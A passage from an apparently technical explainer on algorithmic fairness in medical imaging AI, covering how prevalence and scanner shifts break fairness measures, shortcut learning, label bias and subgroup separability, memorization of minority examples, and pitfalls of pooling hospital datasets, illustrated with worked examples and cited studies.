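In group a, the rate of positive predictions stays at 38% and the predictive value at 63%. A gap of 12 points has opened between the groups in positive predictions, and a gap of 17 points in predictive value, although the network classifies both sick and healthy people in each group as accurately as before. Accuracy stays at 80% in both groups only because the network is right equally often about the sick and the healthy. If its true positive rate were 0.9 and its false positive rate 0.3, accuracy in group b would rise from 76% to 80%, and the groups would differ in accuracy too.

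Each additional percentage point of prevalence raises the share flagged by TPR − FPR points, which is 0.6 here. This difference is larger for networks that separate the sick from the healthy well, so a good network moves further from demographic parity than a poor one when prevalence changes. The predictive value rises fastest when prevalence is low. At the same error rates, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 2% nearly doubles it, from 3.9% to 7.5%, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% adds less than one point. For a rare disease, a small difference in prevalence between two hospitals can therefore greatly change what a positive prediction means.

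### Why demographic parity generally cannot hold at both prevalences

A developer might hope to find a network that meets demographic parity both before and after the change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is impossible except in special cases. Write D for TPR − FPR, so that the share flagged is FPR + p × D, and write p′ for prevalence after the change. Demographic parity in both settings requires

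FPR(a) + p(a) × D(a) = FPR(b) + p(b) × D(b)

FPR(a) + p′(a) × D(a) = FPR(b) + p′(b) × D(b)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

[p′(a) − p(a)] × D(a) = [p′(b) − p(b)] × D(b)

In the example, only group b's prevalence changes, so the left side is zero and the right side is 0.2 × D(b). The two sides can be equal only if D(b) is zero. The network would then flag sick and healthy members of group b at the same rate, so it would be useless for that group.

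If prevalence changes in both groups, parity survives only by coincidence. For instance, when D is 0.6 in group a and 0.3 in group b, a 5-point rise in prevalence in group a must come with a rise of exactly 10 points in group b. Under Asiaee and Aryan's equation, parity can break even when prevalence changes by the same factor in both groups, although they remark that it survives in that case. Suppose D is 0.6 in both groups, and prevalence doubles from 10% to 20% in one and from 20% to 40% in the other. The share flagged then rises by 6 points in the first group and by 12 in the second.

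Predictive parity is similarly fragile. Their equation for it can be rearranged into odds, where the odds of being sick are p/(1 − p):

[p(a)/(1 − p(a))] × [TPR(a)/FPR(a)] = [p(b)/(1 − p(b))] × [TPR(b)/FPR(b)]

The error rates are fixed, so this can hold in both settings only if the odds of being sick change by the same factor in both groups. In the example, the odds go from 3:7 to 1:1 in group b but stay the same in group a.

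These proofs assume fixed thresholds, whereas Asiaee and Aryan's correction algorithm chooses new ones to restore demographic parity. In their simulations without a correction, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far prevalence moved, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled Adult, an older dataset of American incomes, to vary the shares of high earners among women and men. An uncorrected model's demographic parity gap was 0.149 when the shares were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when they were 8% and 45%. The researchers built all these shifts to satisfy their assumption about how populations change, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real populations change this way.

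Results from ordinary medical tests suggest that the assumption is often only roughly true. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, the true positive rate or the false positive rate varied with prevalence, and the false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each additional point of prevalence. At that rate, the 20-point rise in the example would raise group b's false positive rate from 20% to between 22% and 30%, and equalized odds would no longer hold. A likely reason is that many diagnoses depend on whether a measurement passes a cut-off. Where more people are above the cut-off, more of the healthy tend to be just below it, and tests easily misclassify them as sick.

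Differences in disease prevalence also don't fully explain the gaps in chest X-ray networks. Yang and colleagues rebalanced their test images so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

### When conditions within a group change

Equalized odds can break even if prevalence stays constant, because the sick people in a group are not all alike and neither are their images. Suppose a network detects 90% of the sick in group a on every scanner. In group b it detects 90% on old scanners but only 60% on new ones. Group b's true positive rate is then an average over scanners:

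TPR(b) = (share on old scanners) × 0.9 + (share on new scanners) × 0.6

| Group b's scans from old scanners | TPR, group a | TPR, group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

If the developer's hospital has mostly old scanners and the next hospital has mostly new ones, the gap grows from 3 points to 27, even though the network performs the same as before on each type of scanner. In the identity, group a's change is zero and group b's is −0.24, which accounts for the whole increase.

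The network already had this weakness at the first hospital, but it barely showed in the average. Of every 1,000 sick patients in group b, 100 were scanned on a new machine, and the network missed 40 of them. It would have missed 10 of them on old machines, so the new machines added only 30 misses per 1,000 patients. A developer who compared the groups separately on each type of scanner would have found the 30-point gap on the new ones. Anyone who also knew which scanners the second hospital used could have predicted the 27-point gap there.

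A gap can also appear when a network performs equally well for both groups on every scanner. Suppose it detects 90% of sick patients on old scanners and 60% on new ones, in both groups. If each group has 90% of its scans on old scanners, there is no gap. If clinics that mainly serve group b then replace their scanners, so that 90% of group b's scans come from new ones, the true positive rate is 0.87 for group a and 0.63 for group b, a gap of 24 points.

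An evaluator can distinguish these two situations by comparing the groups after giving them the same mix of scanners. The gap then disappears in the second situation but not in the first. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the general method, which adjusts both groups to a common distribution of a chosen variable. The right variable depends on why the groups differ. If the model does not use group membership, adjusting for the inputs accounts for unequal performance when the groups differ only in their inputs, and adjusting for the outcome accounts for it when they differ only in the prevalence of the outcome. If the model does use group membership, neither adjustment is generally sufficient.

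The 90% and 60% are invented, but performance also varies between real machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from three devices at six Swiss screening sites. The study analyzed only 130 cancers, so the detection rate for any one device is uncertain, and it compared devices rather than protected groups.

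The relevant condition can be a characteristic of the patient, such as blood pressure, as well as equipment. *The spectrum effect* reports that, for an exercise test for coronary artery disease, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. If high blood pressure becomes more common in one group, the error rates of such a test can change in that group even if the number of people with the disease stays the same.

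### Which measures carry over, and when

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets out what must stay the same for each measure to carry over from training to deployment, and Schrouff and colleagues used these conditions in their medical cases. V stands for the network's inputs and E for the setting (0 for training, 1 for deployment). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is already known.

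- **Accuracy:** Y ⊥ E | V. People with the same inputs are equally likely to be sick in both settings, so the network's error rate for those inputs is unchanged.
- **Demographic parity:** V ⊥ E | A. The inputs have the same distribution within each group, so the network flags the same share of each group.
- **Equalized odds:** V ⊥ E | Y, A. The inputs have the same distribution among the sick members of each group, and also among the healthy members.

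For equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, the last condition has to hold only among the sick.

The accuracy condition applies only to the error rate for given inputs, not to the average error over everyone. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of clear images and 70% of ambiguous ones. If the ambiguous share of one group's images rises from 10% to 50%, the group's accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, even though the network's error rate on each kind of image stays the same. Singh and colleagues therefore reweight the training data to match the new mix of inputs when they estimate the average error in a new setting.

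The conditions also don't guarantee that the gap they preserve is small. Singh and colleagues simulated flu diagnosis at sites that differed in their age mix and in how well they measured body temperature. A logistic regression that ignored temperature kept its accuracy however much the sites differed, but it violated equalized odds between adults and children more than a model that used temperature did.

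A hospital can check the condition for demographic parity with inputs and group membership alone. The other two conditions also involve the true outcome, so checking them requires labeled cases from the new setting. All three are sufficient but not necessary, since the gap also stays the same if both groups' rates happen to change by the same amount.

Which conditions hold depends partly on what causes what. In diagnosis, the outcome causes the inputs, as when pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray. In many risk predictions, the inputs cause the outcome, as when high blood pressure contributes to a later stroke. Schrouff and colleagues drew separate causal graphs for the two kinds of task. The results below come from applying the three conditions to those graphs, with group membership among the network's inputs. "Yes" means that the measure is sure to carry over.

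| What differs in the new setting | Error at given inputs | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either task: group sizes only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis: prevalence within groups only | No | No | Yes |
| Diagnosis: appearance of the images only | No | No | No |
| Risk prediction: risk factors only | Yes | No | No |
| Risk prediction: outcomes at given risk factors only | No | Yes | No |
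| Either task: group sizes, outcomes and inputs | No | No | No |

The first row shows that every gap stays the same if a new hospital has more older patients but its older and younger patients each resemble their counterparts in the training data. The second row is Asiaee and Aryan's result, and the scanner example belongs in the third.

The fifth row shows that the effect of a shift depends on the kind of task. Suppose a new drug prevents many strokes, but patients' recorded risk factors stay the same. The network flags the same people as before, so if demographic parity held before, it still holds. Fewer of those people have a stroke, so the error rates can change. The reverse happens in diagnosis, where a change in outcomes preserves equalized odds but disrupts demographic parity.

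### Compound shift

A compound shift violates all three conditions because each requires some part of the data to stay fixed, and a compound shift leaves none fixed. In diagnosis, equalized odds requires patients in the same group with the same disease to keep producing the same distribution of images, but a new scanner changes that distribution. Demographic parity requires both this and constant prevalence within each group. Accuracy requires a given image to imply the same probability of disease, which a change in prevalence or scanner can alter. Using fewer inputs does not help because, as Schrouff and colleagues point out, only the empty set of inputs satisfies the conditions under a compound shift. A network with no inputs gives everyone the same prediction.

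If group sizes and prevalence change but the images do not, a model that satisfied equalized odds before the change still satisfies it. That combination seems to be uncommon in medical images. In the skin-condition data from Colombia, group sizes, diagnoses and photographs had all changed. Accuracy for one harmless growth rose with age there but not in the American data, and a change in prevalence alone cannot explain this difference, though the numbers of cases were small. Yang and colleagues found significant differences between their X-ray datasets in both prevalence and images, overall and within groups. With datasets this large, even small differences are statistically significant, so the tests do not show which of them matter most for fairness.

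When several things change together, one change can also hide the effect of another. Suppose, as in the two worked examples, that group b's prevalence rises from 30% to 50% while the share of its scans that come from old machines falls from 90% to 10%. The false positive rate is 0.2 throughout, and group a's prevalence stays at 30% and its true positive rate at 0.9.

| | Group a, both settings | Group b, training | Group b, deployment |
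|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 41.0% | 40.1% | 41.5% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Sick people missed, per 1,000 in the group | 30 | 39 | 185 |

The additional sick people raise the number of positive predictions in group b, but the worse detection lowers it by almost as much. Until diagnoses are confirmed, a hospital can monitor only the share of people flagged, which is nearly equal in the two groups before and after the move. But the number of sick people the network misses in group b more than quadruples.

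## How do deep networks come to rely on features that fail some groups?

The census models used ten features that researchers had chosen, so a developer could see which ones described a person's group. A deep network that reads X-rays learns its own features from the pixels. Its input doesn't list the patient's sex or the make of the scanner, but both can leave traces in the image, and training favors any trace that lowers the average penalty.

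Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, divide the content of an image into disease features (X_Z), such as a shadow on the lung, and group features (X_A). Marks left by equipment count as group features if different groups go to hospitals with different machines, as Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Fair Lunch*. Z is the patient's true condition, and Y is here the label in the dataset, which may be wrong. The data are unbiased in this sense if group features add nothing to what the disease features already reveal about the label:

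P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

If the equation fails, group features improve predictions on the training data, so even a perfectly trained network would use them.

### Three ways group membership can predict the label

The condition may be more common in one group, so that P(Z | A = a) ≠ P(Z | A = b). The same pattern on a scan is then stronger evidence of disease in that group, so a network that detects signs of group membership can predict better. Using these signs is legitimate when age helps to predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, because age is a real risk factor, but not when the difference between groups comes from unequal access to care. In an example from Jones and colleagues, patients of different races have unequal access to a dermatology clinic, so the clinic's data distort how common disease appears to be in each race.

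The condition may also look different across groups, so that P(X_Z | Z, A = a) ≠ P(X_Z | Z, A = b). Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a network should learn this. But if one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, the same disease will look more advanced in that region's scans. A network may then learn to interpret scans differently depending on traces of the local scanner, which would cause errors in a hospital with a different referral policy.

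Finally, people may label the groups by different rules, so that P(Y | Z, A = a) ≠ P(Y | Z, A = b). Doctors who diagnose osteoporosis from CT scans take age into account, so two patients with similar scans can properly receive different diagnoses. The network can safely learn this rule as long as the new hospital follows it too. The difference is illegitimate if, for example, a language model extracts the labels from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. Scanner traces can indicate where a patient was treated, and so how reliable the label is likely to be.

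Jones and colleagues suggest telling legitimate differences from illegitimate ones by asking whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased setting. Developers cannot answer this question from the training data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes chest X-rays in which more men than women have a disease. The cause could be physiology or past inequality in health care, and the images and labels could be the same either way. Making the network ignore sex would remove useful information if the cause is physiology, but a harmful shortcut if it is past inequality.

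### Why training keeps a shortcut when a reliable feature would suffice

In all these cases, group traces help predict the label. But networks also use shortcuts when another feature in the image determines the label completely. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause in linear classifiers, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. They excluded two familiar explanations, that the reliable feature is too noisy and that it is harder to compute than the shortcut.

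Two features are enough for their argument. For an X-ray, let r measure the shadow on the lung, with positive values for sick patients and negative values for healthy ones. Let s be +1 if the patient is lying down and −1 if standing. Networks for detecting COVID-19 have relied on the patient's position as a shortcut, according to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024). The classifier computes the score w_r × r + w_s × s and predicts "sick" if the score is positive. In the training data, 90% of sick patients are lying down and 90% of healthy patients are standing. These patients are the majority, and the other 10% are the minority.

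The margin of a training example is its score if the patient is sick and the negative of its score if the patient is healthy, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. When a linear classifier can get every training example right, long training with the cross-entropy penalty brings it toward the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights, measured by √(w_r² + w_s²), that give every example a margin of at least 1.

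**Geometric skew.** Suppose the faintest shadow in the majority has a size of 0.2, but the much smaller minority happens to contain none fainter than 1. A classifier that uses only the shadow needs w_r = 5 to give the faint cases a margin of 1. By also using the patient's position, it can manage with w_r = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67:

- Faintest majority case: 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1
- Faintest minority case: 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1

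The size of the weights is now 1.8 instead of 5, so this is the max-margin solution. It classifies every training example correctly. But a new sick patient who has a faint shadow and is standing gets a score of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier calls them healthy, even though the shadow alone would have given the right answer.

The skew is the difference between the weights that the reliable feature needs for the minority alone (1 here) and for everyone (5). In collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the necessary weights grow with the number of training images. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. If q is the ratio of the two sizes and the shortcut has values of ±1, they prove that

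1 − 2√q ≤ w_s ≤ 1/q − 1

As the minority shrinks, q approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. When the minority is about as hard to fit as the whole dataset, q is close to 1 and the upper limit is close to 0, so the model gives the shortcut almost no weight.

**Statistical skew.** Now suppose all shadows are equally clear, so that r is always +1 or −1. The max-margin solution is w_r = 1 and w_s = 0, with no use of the shortcut. But training stops long before it gets there. If both weights start at zero, the first update pushes w_r up in proportion to 1 and w_s in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With the penalty e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the weights after training time t are

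w_r = ½ ln[(1 + 1.8t)(1 + 0.2t)]

w_s = ½ ln[(1 + 1.8t)/(1 + 0.2t)]

| Training time t | w_r | w_s | w_s as a share of w_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 8% |

The weight on the shortcut never falls. It matters less over time only because the other weight grows, and that growth slows as the penalties become tiny, since tiny penalties produce tiny updates. Reducing the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the other weight from 17% to 8% takes a thousand times as much training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio generally shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label.

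In this example, the classifier still gets all four combinations of shadow and position right, but it can fail if the shortcut becomes stronger in the new setting. At t = 10, a misleading shortcut more than about 2.2 times as strong as in training would reverse the prediction.

To test for statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new difficult cases, so there was no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs. The researchers caution that the two skews account for failures only in linear models on simple tasks, and that deep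 networks on real data can fail in other ways.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, confirmed the role of large margins but revised the account. They showed that a classifier can give some weight to a shortcut and still classify all new examples correctly, so a nonzero weight does not prove harm. Severe failure also does not require overparameterization (more weights than training examples), which many researchers had considered a cause.

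Researchers trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 examples. One feature was the label itself, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. On a version of this task, a neural network with ordinary training also did worse than guessing, but its accuracy reached 100% when the researchers changed the penalty to discourage very large margins. This supports the view that training for large margins causes the failure, at least in this artificial task.

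### When a network can tell the groups apart

Whether a bias in the labels harms one group or everyone depends partly on subgroup separability, the ease with which a network can identify a person's group from the input. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from a standard rule of probability:

P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

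The last factor is separability. If an image reveals the group, this factor is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the others, so the network can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the network applies a weighted average of the rules to every group.

If a certain kind of ambiguous image should be labeled positive 60% of the time, but a quarter of the positive cases in group b are mislabeled, the training labels will be positive for 60% of these images in group a and 45% in group b. With a threshold of 0.5, a network that can identify the group flags these patients in group a but not in group b. If it cannot identify the group and the groups are the same size, it gives all these patients a score of 0.525 and flags them. But if 40% of group b's positive cases are mislabeled, the shared score falls to 0.48. The network then misses these patients in both groups, so comparing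 the groups shows no gap.

Jones and colleagues measured separability by training networks to identify patients' groups in five medical datasets. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs (PAPILA) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | – | – | 0.89 |
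| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

They then mislabeled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on these data, and tested them with the original labels. Where the AUC in the table was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabeled group generally lost more as separability increased, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in the MIMIC X-rays, where men also lost accuracy even though only women's labels had changed. The researchers think the network learned separate rules for men and women, which left less data for learning each rule.

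All the combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, so the type of image may explain part of this pattern. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* by using a single collection of mammograms. They compared three groups defined by scanner manufacturer, which a network could tell apart perfectly, with three random groups, which it could not tell apart at all. The task was to recognize dense breast tissue. In one group at a time, they relabeled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense. They set the threshold so that the network flagged 10% of the images labeled not dense in the validation set, a separate set of images that developers use for such choices.

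| Mislabeled group | Share of images | True positive rate in that group, correct validation labels | True positive rate in that group, biased validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 75% | 73% |
| GE | 8.3% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| One random group | 33% | 91% | 83% |

Without mislabeling, the rate was 91% to 92% in every group. Mislabeling a small, recognizable group harmed mainly that group, even when the validation labels were correct. Mislabeling Hologic images did little damage until the validation labels were biased too. Many dense images then counted as not dense. Because these images had high scores, the threshold had to rise to keep the flagged share at 10%. The rate fell to 83% in all three random groups, so there was no fairness gap to reveal the damage. Scanner makers are not protected groups, but a protected group can be affected in the same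 way if its members mostly go to clinics with one make of scanner.

Biased labels can also make groups easier to separate inside the network. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline regions in photographs of faces, after shrinking the training outlines for some of the women. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from none to all, the distance between the average representations of women and men grew from 7.5 to 19.0. When the share rose from 50% to 75%, the true gap between women and men in how well the network's outlines fitted grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points, but the gap measured against the biased outlines shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points.

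### Memorizing small groups

A network that relies on a shortcut must still fit the training examples that contradict the shortcut. It can memorize them, which means it gets each one right only because that example was in the training data. Every X-ray has incidental details, such as random noise, that distinguish it from all others. In a task like that of Puli and colleagues, with 298 random features, the overlap of an example's noise with itself is about 298, while its overlap with another example's noise is typically only about 17, positive or negative. Weights aligned with one patient's noise can therefore correct that patient's score while hardly changing anyone else's.

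*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proposes that training favors the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples. If a shortcut works for 90% of patients, the network has to memorize only the other 10%. If the reliable feature is noisy, a network that relies on it may have to memorize more than 10%.

Bayat and colleagues compared training with and without incidental details, using a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of cases. In both versions, the model first learned the shortcut, which brought the penalty close to zero for this majority. Without incidental details, the model could reduce the remaining penalty only by learning the reliable feature, and it then classified new minority examples correctly. When incidental details were present, it memorized the minority examples instead, which brought the penalty to zero, so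 training no longer pushed the weights toward the reliable feature. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear model can classify every training example correctly and still follow the shortcut on practically all new data, so it misclassifies practically every new minority example.

There is evidence that deep networks also memorize minority examples. In a standard test called Waterbirds, most photographs show water birds against water and land birds against land. Bayat and colleagues estimated how strongly a network had memorized each photograph by comparing the probability it gave the correct label with and without that photograph in the training data, using a fast approximation. Scores were higher for birds against the less common background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that certain neurons strongly affect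 a network's accuracy on minority training examples but barely affect its accuracy on majority ones.

The minority in these experiments is the set of examples that contradict the shortcut, which may or may not be a protected group. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the two overlap because gender is a shortcut for hair color. With ordinary training, Bayat and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.6%, but only 47.2% for the worst combination of gender and hair color. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% for the worst combination by carefully tuning the training settings, so accuracy for that group depends heavily on those settings.

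Memorization does not always cause harm. A network that has learned the reliable feature can also memorize a few wrong labels and still predict well for new patients. Training accuracy cannot distinguish this network from one that uses a shortcut and memorizes the exceptions, because both can match every training label in every group. The developer can only tell them apart by testing on new examples, and has to measure accuracy on the minority group separately because that group barely affects the average.

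## What happens when training data from several sources are combined?

Combining data sources can create a shortcut that none of them had on its own. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, knowing which hospital took an X-ray helps to predict the disease in the pooled data, even though it doesn't help to predict who is ill within either hospital. Networks can usually recognize the hospital from the image, so they can learn this shortcut.

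### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute data on 1,000 patients, and 80% of the patients at A are ill but only 10% of those at B. A rule that labels every patient at A as ill and every patient at B as healthy is right about 800 patients at A and 900 at B. Its accuracy is 85%, but it misses all 100 ill patients at B.

Now suppose that two groups use the hospitals in different proportions, but that within each hospital both groups are equally likely to be ill.

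| | Patients at A | Patients at B | Ill at A | Ill at B | Share of the ill whom the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 400 | 80 | 40 | 40/120 = 33% |
| Second group | 900 | 600 | 720 | 60 | 60/780 = 8% |

The rule does not use group membership, yet it misses ill members of the first group more than four times as often as ill members of the second. It also wrongly flags 25% of the second group's healthy members, compared with 5% of the first group's.

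A real network would combine the hospital cue with signs of disease. If it detected 90% of ill patients at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, the true positive rate would be 80% in the first group and 88% in the second. Testing the network at only one hospital would show no gap between the groups.

### Pneumonia at two hospital systems

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH X-rays, so Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on pooled test images just by ranking them by hospital. Their network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same pooled images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

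The pooled figure is higher because the AUC compares random pairs of sick and healthy patients. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly just by identifying the hospital. Within each hospital, pooling brought almost no benefit. Networks trained on data from a single hospital had AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH.

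To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, pooled test images | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
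| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network appeared on pooled images. On images from Indiana, which supplied no training data, the network trained on data with equal prevalence did best. The Indiana set has only 39 images with pneumonia, so the differences in the last column are uncertain.

Data from a single hospital can also come from several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified every portable X-ray in the test set as coming from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

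### Adding a second hospital in 108 comparisons

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding training data from a second hospital does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC, CheXpert, the NIH images and PadChest, which comes from Spain. Each has between 100,000 and 243,000 images. The nine labels were seven diseases, a label for having any of them, and "No Finding". Prevalence varied widely between collections. Edema (fluid in the lungs), for example, appeared in 26% of CheXpert images and 1.2% of PadChest images.

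For each label, the researchers trained one DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on images from one hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals, divided into four groups: the sick and the healthy at each hospital. For each network, they recorded the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. They did this for twelve combinations of a first and a second hospital, with nine labels each, which gave 108 comparisons.

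This design favors pooling because the added images come from a hospital that is part of the test. Even so, adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 comparisons (43%). The share rose to 51% when the researchers kept the training set at its original size by discarding some of the pooled data. Some of the benefit in the other comparisons therefore came from having more images.

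For most diseases, the result was worse when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Adding the NIH images did harm in 59% of cases, and adding the MIMIC images did harm in 33%. Adding a second hospital's images nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often did harm with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on the hospital cue when the disease is easy to recognize. Median worst-group accuracy was still only 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so a network could improve and still perform poorly on its worst group.

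### Evidence that the networks used the hospital

A network that uses the hospital as a sign of disease should become more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the hospital with less, and less accurate for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found both changes in 37 of the 47 harmful comparisons. Learning better signs of the disease itself should not make the network less accurate for any of these patients. In 44 of the 47 harmful comparisons, and in 92 of all 108, the group with the lowest accuracy was one for which the hospital is a misleading sign of disease.

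This evidence is indirect, and the hospitals may also differ in how they label the same disease. But the cue was clearly available to the networks. A simple linear classifier trained on the disease networks' representations identified the hospital almost every time, even for hospitals whose images were not in the networks' training data. The same kind of classifier recognized the disease only 70% to 80% of the time. This test does not show that the cue affected the diagnosis, because a representation can contain information that the final prediction does not use.

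Hiding an X-ray's source from a network would be difficult. Zech and colleagues had noticed that metal markers in the corners of X-rays revealed the hospital, but cropping out the markers would not be enough. When Compton and colleagues gave networks only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image, the networks could still tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time.

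### From hospitals to demographic groups

Compton and colleagues defined their groups by hospital and diagnosis, not by sex, race or age, so their 43% does not measure how often pooling widens a demographic gap. Whether pooling widens such a gap depends on how each demographic group is distributed across the hospitals, as in the example of hospitals A and B.

In real data, the hospital can reveal a lot about who the patients are. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumor images from many hospitals that stain and scan tissue differently. Networks appeared to recognize ancestry from breast cancer images, with an AUC of 0.798, when the same hospitals supplied the training and test images. When no hospital supplied both, the AUC fell to 0.507, close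 to guessing. The networks had apparently recognized the hospitals and inferred ancestry from them.

The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on images from that site misclassified its patients of European ancestry as African more often than networks trained without them. The test included only three patients of European ancestry, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The same problem could affect predictions of survival, which also varies between hospitals. In one type of lung cancer, the AUC for predicting three years without progression fell from 0.589 to 0.485 when the researchers kept the training and test hospitals separate. A network that predicts survival from a hospital's staining would give different predictions to groups that attend different hospitals, even if their tumors were alike.

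### Balancing prevalence across hospitals

One remedy is to make the disease equally common at every hospital in the training data. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease. In the example, this would mean keeping all 100 of hospital B's ill patients and only 25 of its 900 healthy ones. At both hospitals, 80% of patients would then be ill, so the rule "ill if from A" would no longer help, but the training data would lose 875 of B's 1,000 patients.

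Balancing improved on ordinary pooling in 45 of the 47 comparisons where the second hospital had done harm, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had not done harm. Overall, balancing reduced the share of comparisons in which a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy from 43% to 19%.

Balancing has a mixed record partly because it discards data. It did worse than ordinary pooling in 27% of comparisons, but in 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the training sets the same size.

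The hospital can also help predict illness when combined with the image, even if it does not predict illness alone. Suppose hospital A uses a portable scanner for everyone, while hospital B uses one only for ill patients. A balanced training set has 250 ill and 250 healthy patients from each hospital. Of the 750 portable images, 500 show ill patients, and all 250 other images show healthy ones. Traces of the portable scanner in an image therefore still predict illness, and a network that relies on them will wrongly flag healthy patients at A as ill.

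Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) created this situation and two simpler ones in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Their networks judged whether a handwritten digit was small or large, with a strip of colored noise as the shortcut. In each case, they tested the networks on images where the shortcut no longer matched the answer.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
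|---|---|
| Color predicts the answer, no balancing | 38% |
| Color predicts the answer, balanced | 84% |
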